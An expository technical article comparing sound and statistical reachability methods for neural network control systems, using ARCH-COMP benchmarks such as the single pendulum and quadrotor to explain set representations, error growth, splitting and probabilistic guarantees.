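# How statistical and sound reachability methods scale on neural control benchmarks

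## Neural control loops and the two kinds of guarantee

Reachability analysis computes all the states that a dynamical system can reach from a given set of starting states. Engineers use it to prove safety properties, for example that a car keeps its distance from the car ahead whatever its exact starting speed. Simulation alone cannot prove this, because any finite number of runs leaves most starting states untested. The analysis is harder for a neural network control system, in which a neural network reads the measured state of a physical system (the plant) and computes its control input. The network and the plant form a closed loop, so an error in the analysis of one feeds into the analysis of the other.

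Two families of methods analyze such loops. Sound methods use the plant's equations and the network's weights to compute a set meant to contain every possible trajectory. Statistical methods run the loop from many random starting states and compute a set that contains nearly all trajectories, with a stated confidence. Comparing their running times can mislead because the guarantees differ.

### The closed loop, and a pendulum

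*ReachNN* (2019), a paper on one of the sound approaches, defines the loop by six items: a state space, a set of control inputs, a plant equation, a network, a control period and a set of initial states. In symbols,

$$\dot x(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), \qquad u(t) = \kappa(x(kh)) \quad \text{for } kh \le t < (k+1)h.$$

Here $x$ is the vector of state variables, $u$ the control input, $f$ the plant's equation of motion, $\kappa$ the network and $h$ the control period. Under the sample-and-hold rule in the right-hand equation, the network computes an input from the state at time $kh$, and the plant receives that same input until the next sample. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) explains that this rule is needed because no controller can evaluate a network at every instant.

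ARCH-COMP is a yearly "friendly competition" in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems. It has had a neural control category since 2019. Participants in that category get the same plants, networks, initial sets and requirements, and since 2023 the same hardware, which makes the category the natural basis for a comparison.

The competition's single pendulum, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe it, is a ball of mass $m$ at the end of a massless beam of length $L$. A motor at the pivot applies a torque $u$. With $\theta$ for the angle from the upright position, $g$ for gravity and $c$ for friction,

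$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{L}\sin\theta + \frac{1}{mL^2}\,(u - c\,\dot\theta).$$

The benchmark sets $m = L = 0.5$, $g = 1$ and $c = 0$, so the equation becomes $\ddot\theta = 2\sin\theta + 8u$. The first term pulls the pendulum away from upright, and the torque $u$ has to counter it. The two state variables are the angle and the angular velocity, which a neural network maps to a new torque every 0.05 s. *Inverted Pendulum*, a worked example in the documentation of the sound tool JuliaReach, uses a network with two hidden layers of 25 neurons each, which is tiny by current standards.

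The initial set is the rectangle $\theta \in [1, 1.175]$, $\dot\theta \in [0, 0.2]$, so the pendulum starts 57 to 67 degrees from upright and is either at rest or falling slowly. The specification, meaning the property to prove, is that $\theta$ stays in $[0, 1]$ from 0.5 s to 1 s. Almost every starting state is outside that range, so the network has ten control periods to bring the pendulum into it and must then keep it there for ten more.

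The specification holds by a thin margin and fails if the largest starting angle grows from 1.175 to 1.2. JuliaReach shows this by following the trajectory from the top corner of the enlarged set, which is still above 1 just after 0.5 s. The result depends just as much on the sample-and-hold rule. In the 2026 competition, three tools keep the hold and prove the property. The fourth, immrax, supports only a network that reacts continuously, and it finds a violation from the upper corner of the original set, although all four analyses use the same equation of motion, weights and initial set. Anyone comparing tools therefore has to check first that they analysed the same loop.

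### Reachable sets, enclosures and verdicts

Write $\xi(t, x_0)$ for the state at time $t$ of the trajectory that starts in $x_0$, and $X_0$ for the initial set. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, define the reachable set at time $t$ and the reachable tube up to a horizon $H$ as

$$R_t = \{\,\xi(t, x_0) : x_0 \in X_0\,\}, \qquad R_{[0,H]} = \bigcup_{t \in [0,H]} R_t.$$

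For the pendulum, $R_0$ is the starting rectangle in the angle–velocity plane, $R_{0.5}$ is the set of states the pendulum can reach from that rectangle after exactly half a second, and the tube is the region this set sweeps out over time. If a disturbance such as wind acts on the plant, the sets include every state reachable under any disturbance the model allows.

Exact reachable sets usually cannot be computed. For many classes of systems, whether a given state is reachable is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in a finite number of steps for every system in the class. Sound tools therefore compute an over-approximation, or enclosure, $\hat R_t \supseteq R_t$, which contains the true set and usually some unreachable states as well.

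That one-sided error is enough for a proof. Let $S$ be the set of states that the specification permits at time $t$. If $\hat R_t \subseteq S$, then $R_t \subseteq \hat R_t \subseteq S$, so no trajectory can be outside $S$ at that time. If $\hat R_t$ extends outside $S$, however, the system may still be safe. Suppose the enclosure of the pendulum at 0.5 s reaches an angle of 1.02. Some trajectory could be at 1.01, or the highest could be at 0.98, with the rest of the enclosure due to overestimation in the computation. The enclosure alone can't distinguish these cases. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, therefore treat a positive answer as sound and say that the answer UNKNOWN "carries no information", since it occurs both for unsafe systems and for safe ones with loose enclosures.

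ARCH-COMP has three verdicts. "Verified" means the enclosure satisfies the specification. "Falsified" means the tool has found a trajectory that violates it. "Unknown" covers everything else, including runs where the tool stops without an answer.

A falsification needs only one starting state that leads to a violation, so it often takes a fraction of the time of a proof. How reliable it is depends on the tool. Ordinary simulation has numerical errors, so CORA, another sound tool, first looks for a violating run by random simulation and then recomputes that run with sets. On the pendulum, JuliaReach similarly encloses the trajectory from a single starting point and reports a violation only if the entire enclosure lies in the forbidden region, so overapproximation cannot cause a false report. CROWN-Reach, a third entrant, falsifies several instances by random simulation alone.

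A soundness guarantee applies only to the model being analysed. The enclosure covers the trajectories of the equations, but a real pendulum has friction, which this benchmark sets to zero. Althoff and colleagues list conformance checking, which tests whether a model captures all recorded behaviour of the real system, as a separate task. Discretising time also changes the model. ARCH-COMP offers discrete-time versions of its benchmarks, which replace the differential equation with the update $x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x)\,\Delta t$. A proof about the update carries over to the continuous-time model only if the discretisation error is also bounded.

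### The two guarantees in symbols

A sound method promises containment of every trajectory:

$$\xi(t, x_0) \in \hat R_t \quad \text{for all } x_0 \in X_0 \text{ and all } t \in [0, H].$$

A statistical method promises containment of a random trajectory, and promises it only with a certain confidence:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{samples}}\Big(\ \mathbb{P}_{x_0 \sim \mu}\big(\xi(t, x_0) \notin \hat R_t \text{ for some } t\big) \le \varepsilon\ \Big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

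The inner probability in the second line is taken over a new starting state, drawn from a probability distribution $\mu$ on $X_0$, with the computed set held fixed. The chance that the run from this state leaves the set at some point must be no larger than $\varepsilon$, the miss probability. But the set was computed from random samples, and an unlucky draw can produce a set that is too small. The outer probability is therefore taken over the draw of the samples, and the inner statement must hold with confidence at least $1 - \delta$. This kind of bound is called "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to $\delta$ and "approximately" to $\varepsilon$. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) uses $\beta$ instead of $\delta$.

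Suppose an analyst has a candidate tube for the pendulum and makes 1,000 fresh random runs, none of which leaves the tube. If the true miss probability were above 0.01, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be below $0.99^{1000}$, about 4 in 100,000. So the analyst can claim $\varepsilon = 0.01$ with $\delta \approx 0.00004$. This is the simplest case of the holdout method, which Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*. The analyst only has to be able to run the loop and doesn't need its equations.

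Under the statistical claim, the missing 1 percent can lie anywhere in the initial set. For the pendulum, the corner rectangle with $\theta$ above 1.1575 and $\dot\theta$ above 0.18 makes up exactly 1 percent of the initial set's area. Under a uniform distribution, a claim with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ can therefore hold even if every trajectory from that corner leaves the tube. One would expect problems in that corner, given what happens when the initial set grows a little. A sound enclosure contains every trajectory from the initial set, so it also satisfies the statistical claim with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$ for any distribution.

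Inflating the statistical set to cover the runs it misses can take a very large number of samples in high dimensions, as a 2025 paper by Dietrich and colleagues shows. Suppose the amount by which a run overshoots the permitted limit changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between starting states. On a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, a region of probability $\varepsilon$ can then hide an overshoot of $L\varepsilon^{1/d}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is $0.1L$ in two dimensions and $0.68L$ in twelve, so the same miss probability gives a weaker bound on the worst overshoot as the dimension grows. Guaranteeing an overshoot of at most $\gamma$ from samples and $L$ alone takes on the order of $(L/\gamma)^d$ runs, which for $L/\gamma = 10$ is a hundred in two dimensions and a trillion in twelve. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that this is rarely worth the effort, and that anyone who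 knows enough about the dynamics to do it could often compute a conventional enclosure instead.

### The missing distribution

Unlike the sound guarantee, the statistical one depends on the distribution $\mu$. ARCH-COMP benchmarks specify a box of starting states but not how likely each state is, because sound tools do not need this information. A statistical analyst therefore has to choose $\mu$, and the usual choice is the uniform distribution, which the 2025 paper uses in all its examples. Disturbances also need a distribution. For example, the competition's unicycle benchmark, a simple car model, has an error term between $-0.0001$ and $0.0001$, and a random trajectory is only defined once that term has a distribution.

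A miss probability of 0.01 under the uniform distribution means that trajectories starting in up to 1% of the box, by volume, may leave the tube. It also limits how often a deployed system will leave the tube only if the system starts uniformly across the box. If some starting states are up to ten times as likely as they are under the uniform distribution, the miss probability can rise to 0.1 for the same tube.

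The formula above counts a run as a miss if it leaves the tube at any moment. Some guarantees cover only a single instant, and their miss probabilities can add up over a run. If the miss probability is $\varepsilon$ at each of the pendulum's 20 control steps, the bound for the whole run can be as large as $20\varepsilon$. Samples at discrete instants also give no guarantee for the time in between unless the method adds an argument for it.

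Not every statistical tool reports both a confidence level and a miss probability. GoTube, the first statistical tool in the neural control category, took part in 2024. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) gives its confidence level, 90 percent, but no miss probability. The report marks GoTube's "verified" results with the same tick as those of the four sound tools. A "falsified" result has a closer meaning across the two kinds of tool, because both base it on a trajectory that breaks the specification.

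### Three scales

The families can be compared by running time, number of state variables and length of run. Running time is the simplest measure, though Sasaki and colleagues caution that a tool's programming language affects it even on identical hardware. The number of state variables is the usual measure of problem size, and ranges from two for the pendulum to twelve for the competition's quadrotor and airplane. It is a rough measure because the length of the run also matters, since errors can build up each time the network acts. The pendulum's network acts 20 times before the specification ends. CartPole, a pole balanced on a cart, has only four state variables, but its network acts every 0.02 s for 10 s, or 500 times.

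Tightness is how little the computed set exceeds the true reachable set. Xie and Alanwar measure it by the volume of the enclosure. Sound enclosures all contain the true set, so a smaller one is better and will prove some properties that a larger one leaves undecided. But a smaller statistical set may either have less slack or omit more reachable states, and one cannot tell which without looking at $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the distribution they are based on.

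## How sound tools compute a set and what makes them slow

A sound tool advances one control period at a time. It starts each period with a set that contains every state the system can be in, and computes another such set for the end of the period. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a short loop that most sound tools follow. The tools differ mainly in the kind of set they use, which largely determines how much unreachable space they add in each period and how long each period takes to compute.

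### One control step

At time zero, the pendulum's set is the rectangle of starting angles and velocities. The tool first computes a set containing every torque the network could return for states in that rectangle, working through the network layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a nonlinear activation function at every neuron. Many set representations handle the multiplication exactly, but the tool has to replace the activation function's curve with something simpler and add an error term that covers the difference.

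Next comes the plant. The torque stays constant for 0.05 s, so the tool can treat it as a third state variable whose derivative is zero, and then solve the equation of motion for all starting states at once. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, describe a common way to do this, Picard iteration. It starts with a crude guess at the trajectory and inserts the guess into the equation to get a better one. If the pendulum starts at angle $\theta_0$ with angular velocity $\omega_0$, one round gives

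$$\theta(t) \approx \theta_0 + \omega_0 t, \qquad \omega(t) \approx \omega_0 + (2\sin\theta_0 + 8u)\,t,$$

and further rounds add higher powers of $t$. After a few rounds the tool stops and has to bound what it left out. It guesses an interval for the error, runs another round with that interval included, and checks whether the new error fits inside the old one. If it does, the interval covers the true solution. If not, the tool tries a larger interval.

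The resulting set has a longer description than the one the period began with, so the tool has to shorten it. The competition's quadrotor network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. If each neuron adds one error term, the description gains 192 terms per control step and 9,600 over the whole run. Tools therefore merge small terms into a box, or move the high powers of a polynomial into its error interval. Both methods make the set slightly larger. The next period starts from this simplified set, and the pendulum run has twenty periods.

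### Boxes, zonotopes, stars and Taylor models

The set that takes the least computation is a box, which has a lower and an upper bound for each state variable. immrax can work with boxes alone. As Sasaki and colleagues explain, it builds a larger system of equations, and one trajectory of that system encloses all trajectories of the original. With boxes, the variables of the larger system are the bounds, so the pendulum needs only four variables. But a box can't represent relations between variables, such as the pendulum moving fastest where its angle is largest. immrax's newer algorithm uses polytopes, which are sets defined by linear inequalities. For example, adding $\theta + \omega \le 1.3$ to the pendulum's starting rectangle cuts off its top corner, leaving a shape that a box can't represent exactly.

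A zonotope consists of a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_i$, the generators, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1:

$$Z = \Big\{\,c + \sum_i \beta_i g_i \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1\,\Big\}.$$

For the pendulum's rectangle, the centre is $(1.0875, 0.1)$ and the generators are $(0.0875, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$. If the pendulum drifts for 0.05 s at constant velocity, $\theta$ grows by $0.05\,\omega$. The centre moves to $(1.0925, 0.1)$, the second generator becomes $(0.005, 0.1)$, and the rectangle becomes a parallelogram. The zonotope describes this parallelogram exactly. A box around it would also contain the largest angle combined with zero velocity, a state the drifting pendulum can't reach.

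Neural networks bend sets, so a zonotope, which has flat sides, can generally only approximate a network's output set. The most common activation function, ReLU, returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero otherwise. For an input $x$ between −1 and 1, the output lies between $0.5x$ and $0.5x + 0.5$. Tools that use zonotopes for the network, such as JuliaReach, can replace the ReLU with $0.5x + 0.25 \pm 0.25$ and store the error as a new generator.

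CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow powers and products of the factors $\beta_i$. They can represent the parabolic arc $(\beta, \beta^2)$ exactly, whereas an ordinary zonotope can do little better than the rectangle $[-1,1] \times [0,1]$. They also allow a closer approximation of the ReLU. On $[-1,1]$, the curve $0.25x^2 + 0.5x + 0.125$ stays within 0.125 of it, half the error of the straight line. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022), which presents CORA's method, uses them despite the extra effort because the image of a set under a network usually has a complicated shape, and convex enclosures are often too loose to prove anything.

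NNV, a sound tool that took part in 2024, uses star sets. Like a zonotope, a star has a centre and generators, but its factors must satisfy linear inequalities instead of each ranging freely over $[-1, 1]$. A star can enclose the ReLU in the triangle with corners $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which has half the area of the zonotope's band. Finding the largest value of a variable in a star requires solving a linear program, whereas a zonotope needs only a sum. NNV can also compute the image of a ReLU network exactly by splitting the set in two at each neuron whose input can have either sign. $N$ such neurons can produce up to $2^N$ pieces.

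A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an error interval. Over the pendulum's starting angles,

$$\sin\theta \in 0.8855 + 0.4647\,(\theta - 1.0875) + [-0.0036,\, 0].$$

A plain interval would bound the sine only between 0.841 and 0.923, a range of about 0.08. The Taylor model leaves 0.0036 uncertain and expresses the rest as a function of $\theta$. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach use Taylor models for the plant. CROWN-Reach pairs them with CROWN, which bounds a network from above and below by linear functions of its input. POLAR-Express uses Taylor models for both the plant and the network, and they express each reachable state as a function of the run's initial state.

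### How the error builds up

The wrapping effect occurs when each step encloses a set in a simple shape that doesn't fit it exactly, and the next step carries the added space forward as if it were reachable. For example, rotating the square $[-1,1]^2$ by 45 degrees and enclosing the result in an upright box gives a box $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the square. Repeating this with each new box completes a full turn after eight enclosures. The true set is then the original square, but the computed one is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area.

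One remedy is to delay the enclosure. Eight rotations by 45 degrees multiply out to no rotation, so a tool that combines them first and draws a single box at the end loses nothing. Taylor models also need this remedy, since their error part is a box. POLAR-Express therefore leaves the error intervals inside the network unevaluated and stores each with the matrix that acts on it. Wang and colleagues calculate that this makes the running time grow with the square of the number of layers instead of in proportion to it.

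A second source of error, specific to feedback, is losing track of how the control input depends on the state. For example, if the controller returns $u = -x/2$ and the next state is $x + u$, the state halves at every step. Starting from $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, a tool that passes on only the range of the control input, $[-0.5, 0.5]$, computes that $x + u$ is in $[-1.5, 1.5]$. The computed set grows by half at every step, and after ten steps it is about 59,000 times as wide as the true set.

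Wang and colleagues classify CORA, JuliaReach and NNV as tools that enclose the range of the reachable states. They classify POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 as tools that enclose the function from a starting state to a later one, which keeps the link between the state $x$ and the input $u$. The division is not exact, because a zonotope that covers both state and input can share generators between the two and so preserve part of the link.

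Loose sets also slow the computation, because larger sets are harder to pass through the plant. Wang and colleagues built a baseline that bounds the network's output with α,β-CROWN, an efficient network verifier, and sends the resulting range to a separate plant solver. On a plant with two state variables and 35 control steps, the baseline ran for 230 s without determining whether the property held. POLAR-Express proved the property in under 0.2 s on a single thread.

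The number of control steps matters because the error compounds with each one. CartPole calls its network 500 times, while the quadrotor calls its network 50 times, once every 0.1 s for 5 s. If each step made the set 1 percent too wide, the set would be 1.6 times as wide as it should be after 50 steps and 145 times as wide after 500. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that most tools fail on CartPole because its control steps are so frequent. CORA proves only a version of CartPole with a smaller initial set, and takes 227 s to do so with four state variables, compared with 33 s for the quadrotor with twelve.

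The step count is probably only part of the explanation. CartPole also has an unusually strict target. The cart's position and the pole's angle both start within ±0.1 and have to be within ±0.001 from 8 s on, so any successful enclosure has to shrink a hundredfold by then. CORA's enclosure also explodes on the spacecraft docking benchmark, which has only 40 control steps and a linear plant but a large initial set, spanning 36 units on each position axis.

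### Splitting the initial set

A smaller initial set helps because the errors shrink faster than the set does. In the Taylor model of the sine, the error interval accounts for the curvature missing from the straight-line approximation. Its width grows with the square of the range of angles, so halving the range cuts the error to about a quarter. A tool can therefore reduce the error by splitting the initial set into pieces, analysing each one separately and taking the union of the results. If every piece satisfies the specification, so does the whole set.

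Cutting each of $n$ axes into $k$ parts gives $k^n$ pieces. Two parts per axis make 4 pieces for the pendulum, 16 for a system with four state variables and 4,096 for one with twelve. The counts that Sasaki and colleagues and, for NNV, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report are lower than such a grid would suggest for the larger systems:

| Benchmark | Tool | Cuts along the split axes | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
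| Single pendulum | JuliaReach | 3 × 4 | 12 |
| Single pendulum | NNV | 35 × 40 | 1,400 |
| TORA, ReLU network | CROWN-Reach | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| TORA, ReLU network | JuliaReach | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 | 240 |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | JuliaReach | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 | 72 |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 | 225 |
| Navigation, standard network | CROWN-Reach | 40 × 16 | 640 |
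| Navigation, robust network | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 | 25 |
| Navigation, robust network | immrax | 15 × 15 | 225 |
| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 | 1,024 |

In TORA, a rotating weight has to bring a cart on a spring to rest, and in the navigation benchmark, a robot has to steer around an obstacle. The pendulum is the smallest system but has the largest count. NNV cuts its rectangle into 1,400 pieces, more than a hundred times as many as JuliaReach needs for the same network and property. NNV also splits TORA's initial set into 384 pieces for the network with sigmoid activations and 768 for the one that combines ReLU and tanh, while JuliaReach proves both properties without splitting. The number of pieces evidently depends at least as much on how well a tool tracks the loop as on the number of state variables. Which tool needs fewer pieces also varies by benchmark. CROWN-Reach needs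 a twentieth of JuliaReach's pieces on TORA but three times as many on the double pendulum.

The two navigation networks have the same architecture, two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and control the same robot. Their developers trained one in the usual way and the other on sets of states instead of single points, to make it less sensitive to small changes in its input. CROWN-Reach uses 25 pieces with the second network instead of 640, so the weights can matter as much as the size of the network.

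CROWN-Reach keeps the quadrotor analysis feasible by splitting only four of the starting set's twelve axes. The drone's three angles and three rotation rates all start at exactly zero, so only its three positions and three velocities are uncertain. The tool cuts each position axis into eight parts and one velocity axis into two, which gives 1,024 pieces. Cutting all six uncertain axes into eight parts would give 262,144 pieces, and cutting all twelve axes that way would give about 69 billion. Even with the 1,024 pieces running in parallel, the analysis takes close to an hour.

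Pieces also differ in how long they take to compute. JuliaReach processes its 240 TORA boxes one after another in 66 s, about a quarter of a second each. It needs 11 s for a double pendulum box, with much stricter error settings and a more complicated equation of motion.

### What grows with the state and what with the network

How fast the computation grows with the number of state variables $n$ depends on what the tool stores. The table lists how many numbers are needed to store one set, not counting time as a variable, and how many pieces result from halving every axis once.

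| | $n = 2$ | $n = 12$ | $n = 72$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 4 | 24 | 144 |
| Taylor model of degree 1 | 10 | 180 | 5,400 |
| Taylor model of degree 3 | 24 | 5,484 | 4.9 million |
| Pieces after halving every axis | 4 | 4,096 | 5 × 10²¹ |

The first three rows grow polynomially, in proportion to $n$ for the box, $n^2$ for degree 1 and roughly $n^4$ for degree 3. Only the last row grows exponentially. A tool that never splits can therefore handle fairly high dimensions if its sets stay tight enough. Older methods such as *ReachNN* scaled exponentially even before any splitting. They approximated the network as a whole by sampling its input space, which limits them to a few dimensions, according to Wang and colleagues.

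Polynomial growth can still be steep. Wang and colleagues time the network and plant parts of POLAR-Express separately on a single thread. A satellite attitude problem with six state variables takes 10 s for the network and 0.5 s for the plant, while a quadrotor with twelve takes 809 s and 198 s. The plants and the lengths of the runs differ, so not all of the increase comes from the dimension. But the network time grows 80-fold even though the two networks are almost the same size, each with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. This is consistent with each neuron carrying a polynomial in all the starting variables. Verisig 2.0, which also uses Taylor models, ran for almost five hours on the first control step of this quadrotor and then failed.

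The effect of network size is clearest in two of the smaller benchmarks, both with three state variables and ten control steps. The network part takes 0.17 s with two hidden layers of 20 sigmoid neurons and 3.7 s with three layers of 100. This is about 22 times as long for a network with about 40 times as many weights. The plant part takes 0.02 s in both.

Larger networks thus take longer to analyze, but for approximate methods the time does not grow exponentially with network size. Tools that compute bounds for a network in isolation can handle far larger networks than those in the competition, which have fewer than a thousand neurons and at most five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the remaining scaling problems come from the repeated interaction between network and plant.

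### What parallel hardware changes

Neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, and neither do the pieces of a split initial set, so a tool can process them in parallel. Control steps have to run in order because each needs the set from the step before. POLAR-Express spreads the network computation over 12 threads, which cuts the quadrotor's time from 809 s to 317 s but does not speed up the plant computation. On the smallest problems, using more threads is slower. One network takes 0.09 s on a single thread and 0.54 s on twelve.

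Graphics processors (GPUs) go much further, but they work best on arrays whose size is fixed in advance. The number of terms in an ordinary Taylor model varies, so Shen and Chou restrict the polynomial in their tool DiffReach to its linear part plus, optionally, one kind of quadratic term. Memory then grows with $n^2$, and they have run the tool on a system with 72 state variables. Splitting also takes little extra time on a GPU. In one of their tests, splitting into eight pieces reduces the volume of the computed set from 92 to 28 and raises the time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

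The number of pieces still grows exponentially with the number of axes split. Shen and Chou also analyse a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. Going from one piece to 512 increases the computation time from 0.05 s to 0.39 s and narrows the computed range of the arm's tip by 13 percent in one direction and 27 percent in the other. But 512 pieces are only enough to halve nine of the 40 axes. Halving all of them would make about a trillion pieces, which would take the GPU 26 years at the same rate.

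A faster processor does not stop the error from compounding either. This is clearest with boxes. In Shen and Chou's quadrotor test, immrax, which uses boxes, was slightly faster than DiffReach, but in up to 95 percent of cases its sets grew until the numbers overflowed. Cutting each initial set into 64 parts still left them very loose. DiffReach has the same problem on longer runs. For a quadrotor under neural control, its median set has 1.9 times the volume of a set estimated by dense sampling. When the run is five times as long, the ratio is 18.6, and that median excludes the 42 percent of runs whose sets became infinite. Cutting each initial set into eight parts lowers the ratio to 6.2 and the share of excluded runs to 24 percent.

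## How statistical methods compute a set and what makes them slow

A statistical tool simulates trajectories, each from one starting state, and draws a set around the results, rather than passing a set through the loop. Overestimation therefore doesn't build up from one control step to the next, and simulating 500 control steps takes ten times as long as simulating 50. The running time depends mainly on how many simulations the tool needs, which depends on the guarantee it provides.

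Most statistical tools bound the probability that a run falls outside the computed set. The number of runs needed for this bound can be independent of the number of state variables. Other tools guarantee that the computed set is geometrically close to the true one, or that it contains the whole true set with a stated confidence. The number of runs needed for these guarantees grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

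### Testing a finished set on fresh runs

The pendulum's 1,000 clean runs were an example of the holdout method, which tests a finished tube on fresh runs, however the analyst obtained the tube. With $m$ runs and a miss probability above $\varepsilon$, the chance that all of them stay inside is below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, and the analyst wants it to be at most $\delta$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

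For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$ the quotient is 1,374.6, so 1,375 clean runs are enough. The derivation does not use the system's state, so the pendulum and the twelve-variable quadrotor need the same number of runs.

When $\varepsilon$ is small, $m$ is close to $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$, so reducing the miss probability $\varepsilon$ adds far more runs than reducing $\delta$ by the same factor to raise confidence. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, reducing $\delta$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ only doubles the number of runs, to 2,750. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$, reducing $\varepsilon$ from $0.01$ to $0.0001$ raises it to 138,149.

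If $k$ of the $m$ runs leave the tube, the analyst can still claim any $\varepsilon$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i}\,\varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{m-i} \le \delta.$$

The left side is the probability of at most $k$ misses when the true miss probability is $\varepsilon$. One miss in the 1,375 runs raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.2 percent.

The runs used to fit the tube can't also be used to test it, so a fixed number of runs has to be split between the two. In 2025 Dietrich and colleagues tried several splits of 3,000 runs on a chaotic oscillator with two state variables, at $\delta = 10^{-9}$. An even split gave a bound of $\varepsilon = 0.018$. With 10 runs for fitting and 2,990 for testing, the bound was 0.776, because a tube fitted to ten runs misses most of the others. With 2,990 for fitting and 10 for testing, it was 0.874, the lowest bound possible with ten test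 runs even if all of them stay inside the tube.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the held-out runs to choose the radius of the tube. Each run gets a score, for example its largest distance from the run that starts in the centre of the initial set. The radius is the score at rank $\lceil (m+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$ when the $m$ scores are sorted from smallest to largest. A new run's score is equally likely to land in any of the $m+1$ gaps around the old ones, so it exceeds the radius with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

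With $m = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the rule picks the 951st score, and a new run stays inside with probability $951/1001$, or just over 95 percent. But this is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with new calibration runs. For one set of 1,000 runs, the coverage (the probability that the resulting tube contains a new run) is itself random. When the scores have no ties, it follows the distribution

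$$\text{Beta}(m+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (m+1)\varepsilon \rfloor,$$

which here is $\text{Beta}(951, 50)$, with a mean of 0.950 and a standard deviation of 0.007. Almost half of all calibration sets therefore give a tube with less than 95 percent coverage. At $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the 951st score supports only $\varepsilon \approx 0.09$. To claim $\varepsilon = 0.05$ with that confidence, the analyst has to take the 980th score and accept a larger tube.

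Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, show that the conformal calculation leads to the same inequality as the test with $k$ misses. Their derivation sets the error rate after counting the misses, but Dietrich and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that conformal prediction requires an error rate fixed in advance. They fix this by making the statement hold for all possible values of $k$ at once, which replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/(m+1)$. For 1,375 runs with no misses, this raises the bound on the error rate from 1 to 1.5 percent. An analyst who only wants to test a fixed set can avoid this increase by using the holdout argument, which allows any $k$ and gives Lin and Bansal's inequality directly.

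Strict requirements can require millions of simulated runs. In their main example, Lin and Bansal tested a learned set of supposedly safe starting states for three cars, with nine state variables in total, on 3,684,118 runs, the number given by the formula for clean runs with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and $\delta = 10^{-16}$. At a millisecond per run, the simulations would take about an hour. Of these runs, 731 were unsafe, so the bound they could claim was $\varepsilon = 0.00026$.

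The number of runs needed can depend on the number of state variables, depending on the choice of score. Some methods calibrate a separate margin for every state variable at every time step and then add up the miss probabilities. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, explain that with $n$ variables and $K$ steps, each margin may then miss with probability at most $\varepsilon/(nK)$ to keep the total within $\varepsilon$. The rank rule needs at least $1/\delta - 1$ runs to give a finite margin with miss probability $\delta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 99 runs with one score for the whole trajectory, but 3,999 with separate margins for the pendulum's 2 variables and 20 steps, and 59,999 for the quadrotor's 12 variables and 50 steps. Hashemi and colleagues avoid this increase by scoring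 each run by its largest weighted error over all variables and steps.

### Fitting a shape to all the samples

Scenario optimisation uses the same runs to compute the set and to certify it. The analyst chooses a family of shapes with $d$ adjustable parameters, such as boxes, and computes the smallest one that contains all $N$ sampled states. The guarantee comes from how few samples determine the shape, since counting misses proves nothing when every sample is inside by construction. In two dimensions, the smallest box normally touches four samples, one on each side. Removing any other sample leaves the box unchanged, so the remaining samples act much like fresh test runs.

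If the fitting problem is convex, which rules out shapes such as a union of freely placed balls, a sufficient number of samples is

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + d\right).$$

This condition simplifies a sharper one from Dietrich and colleagues, which is the inequality for $k$ misses with $k = d-1$. In effect, the sharper condition treats the fitted shape as if $d-1$ test runs had missed it. The value of $d$ depends on the number of state variables, $n$. A box has a lower and an upper bound on each axis, so $d = 2n$. An ellipsoid has $n$ parameters for its centre and $n(n+1)/2$ for its axes, so $d = n + n(n+1)/2$. The numbers below are for $n = 12$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$.

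| Shape | Parameters $d$ | Samples, simple formula | Samples, sharper condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 24 | 7,600 | 5,500 |
| One ellipsoid | 90 | 20,800 | 14,200 |
| 50 boxes, one per control step | 1,200 | 243,000 | 137,000 |

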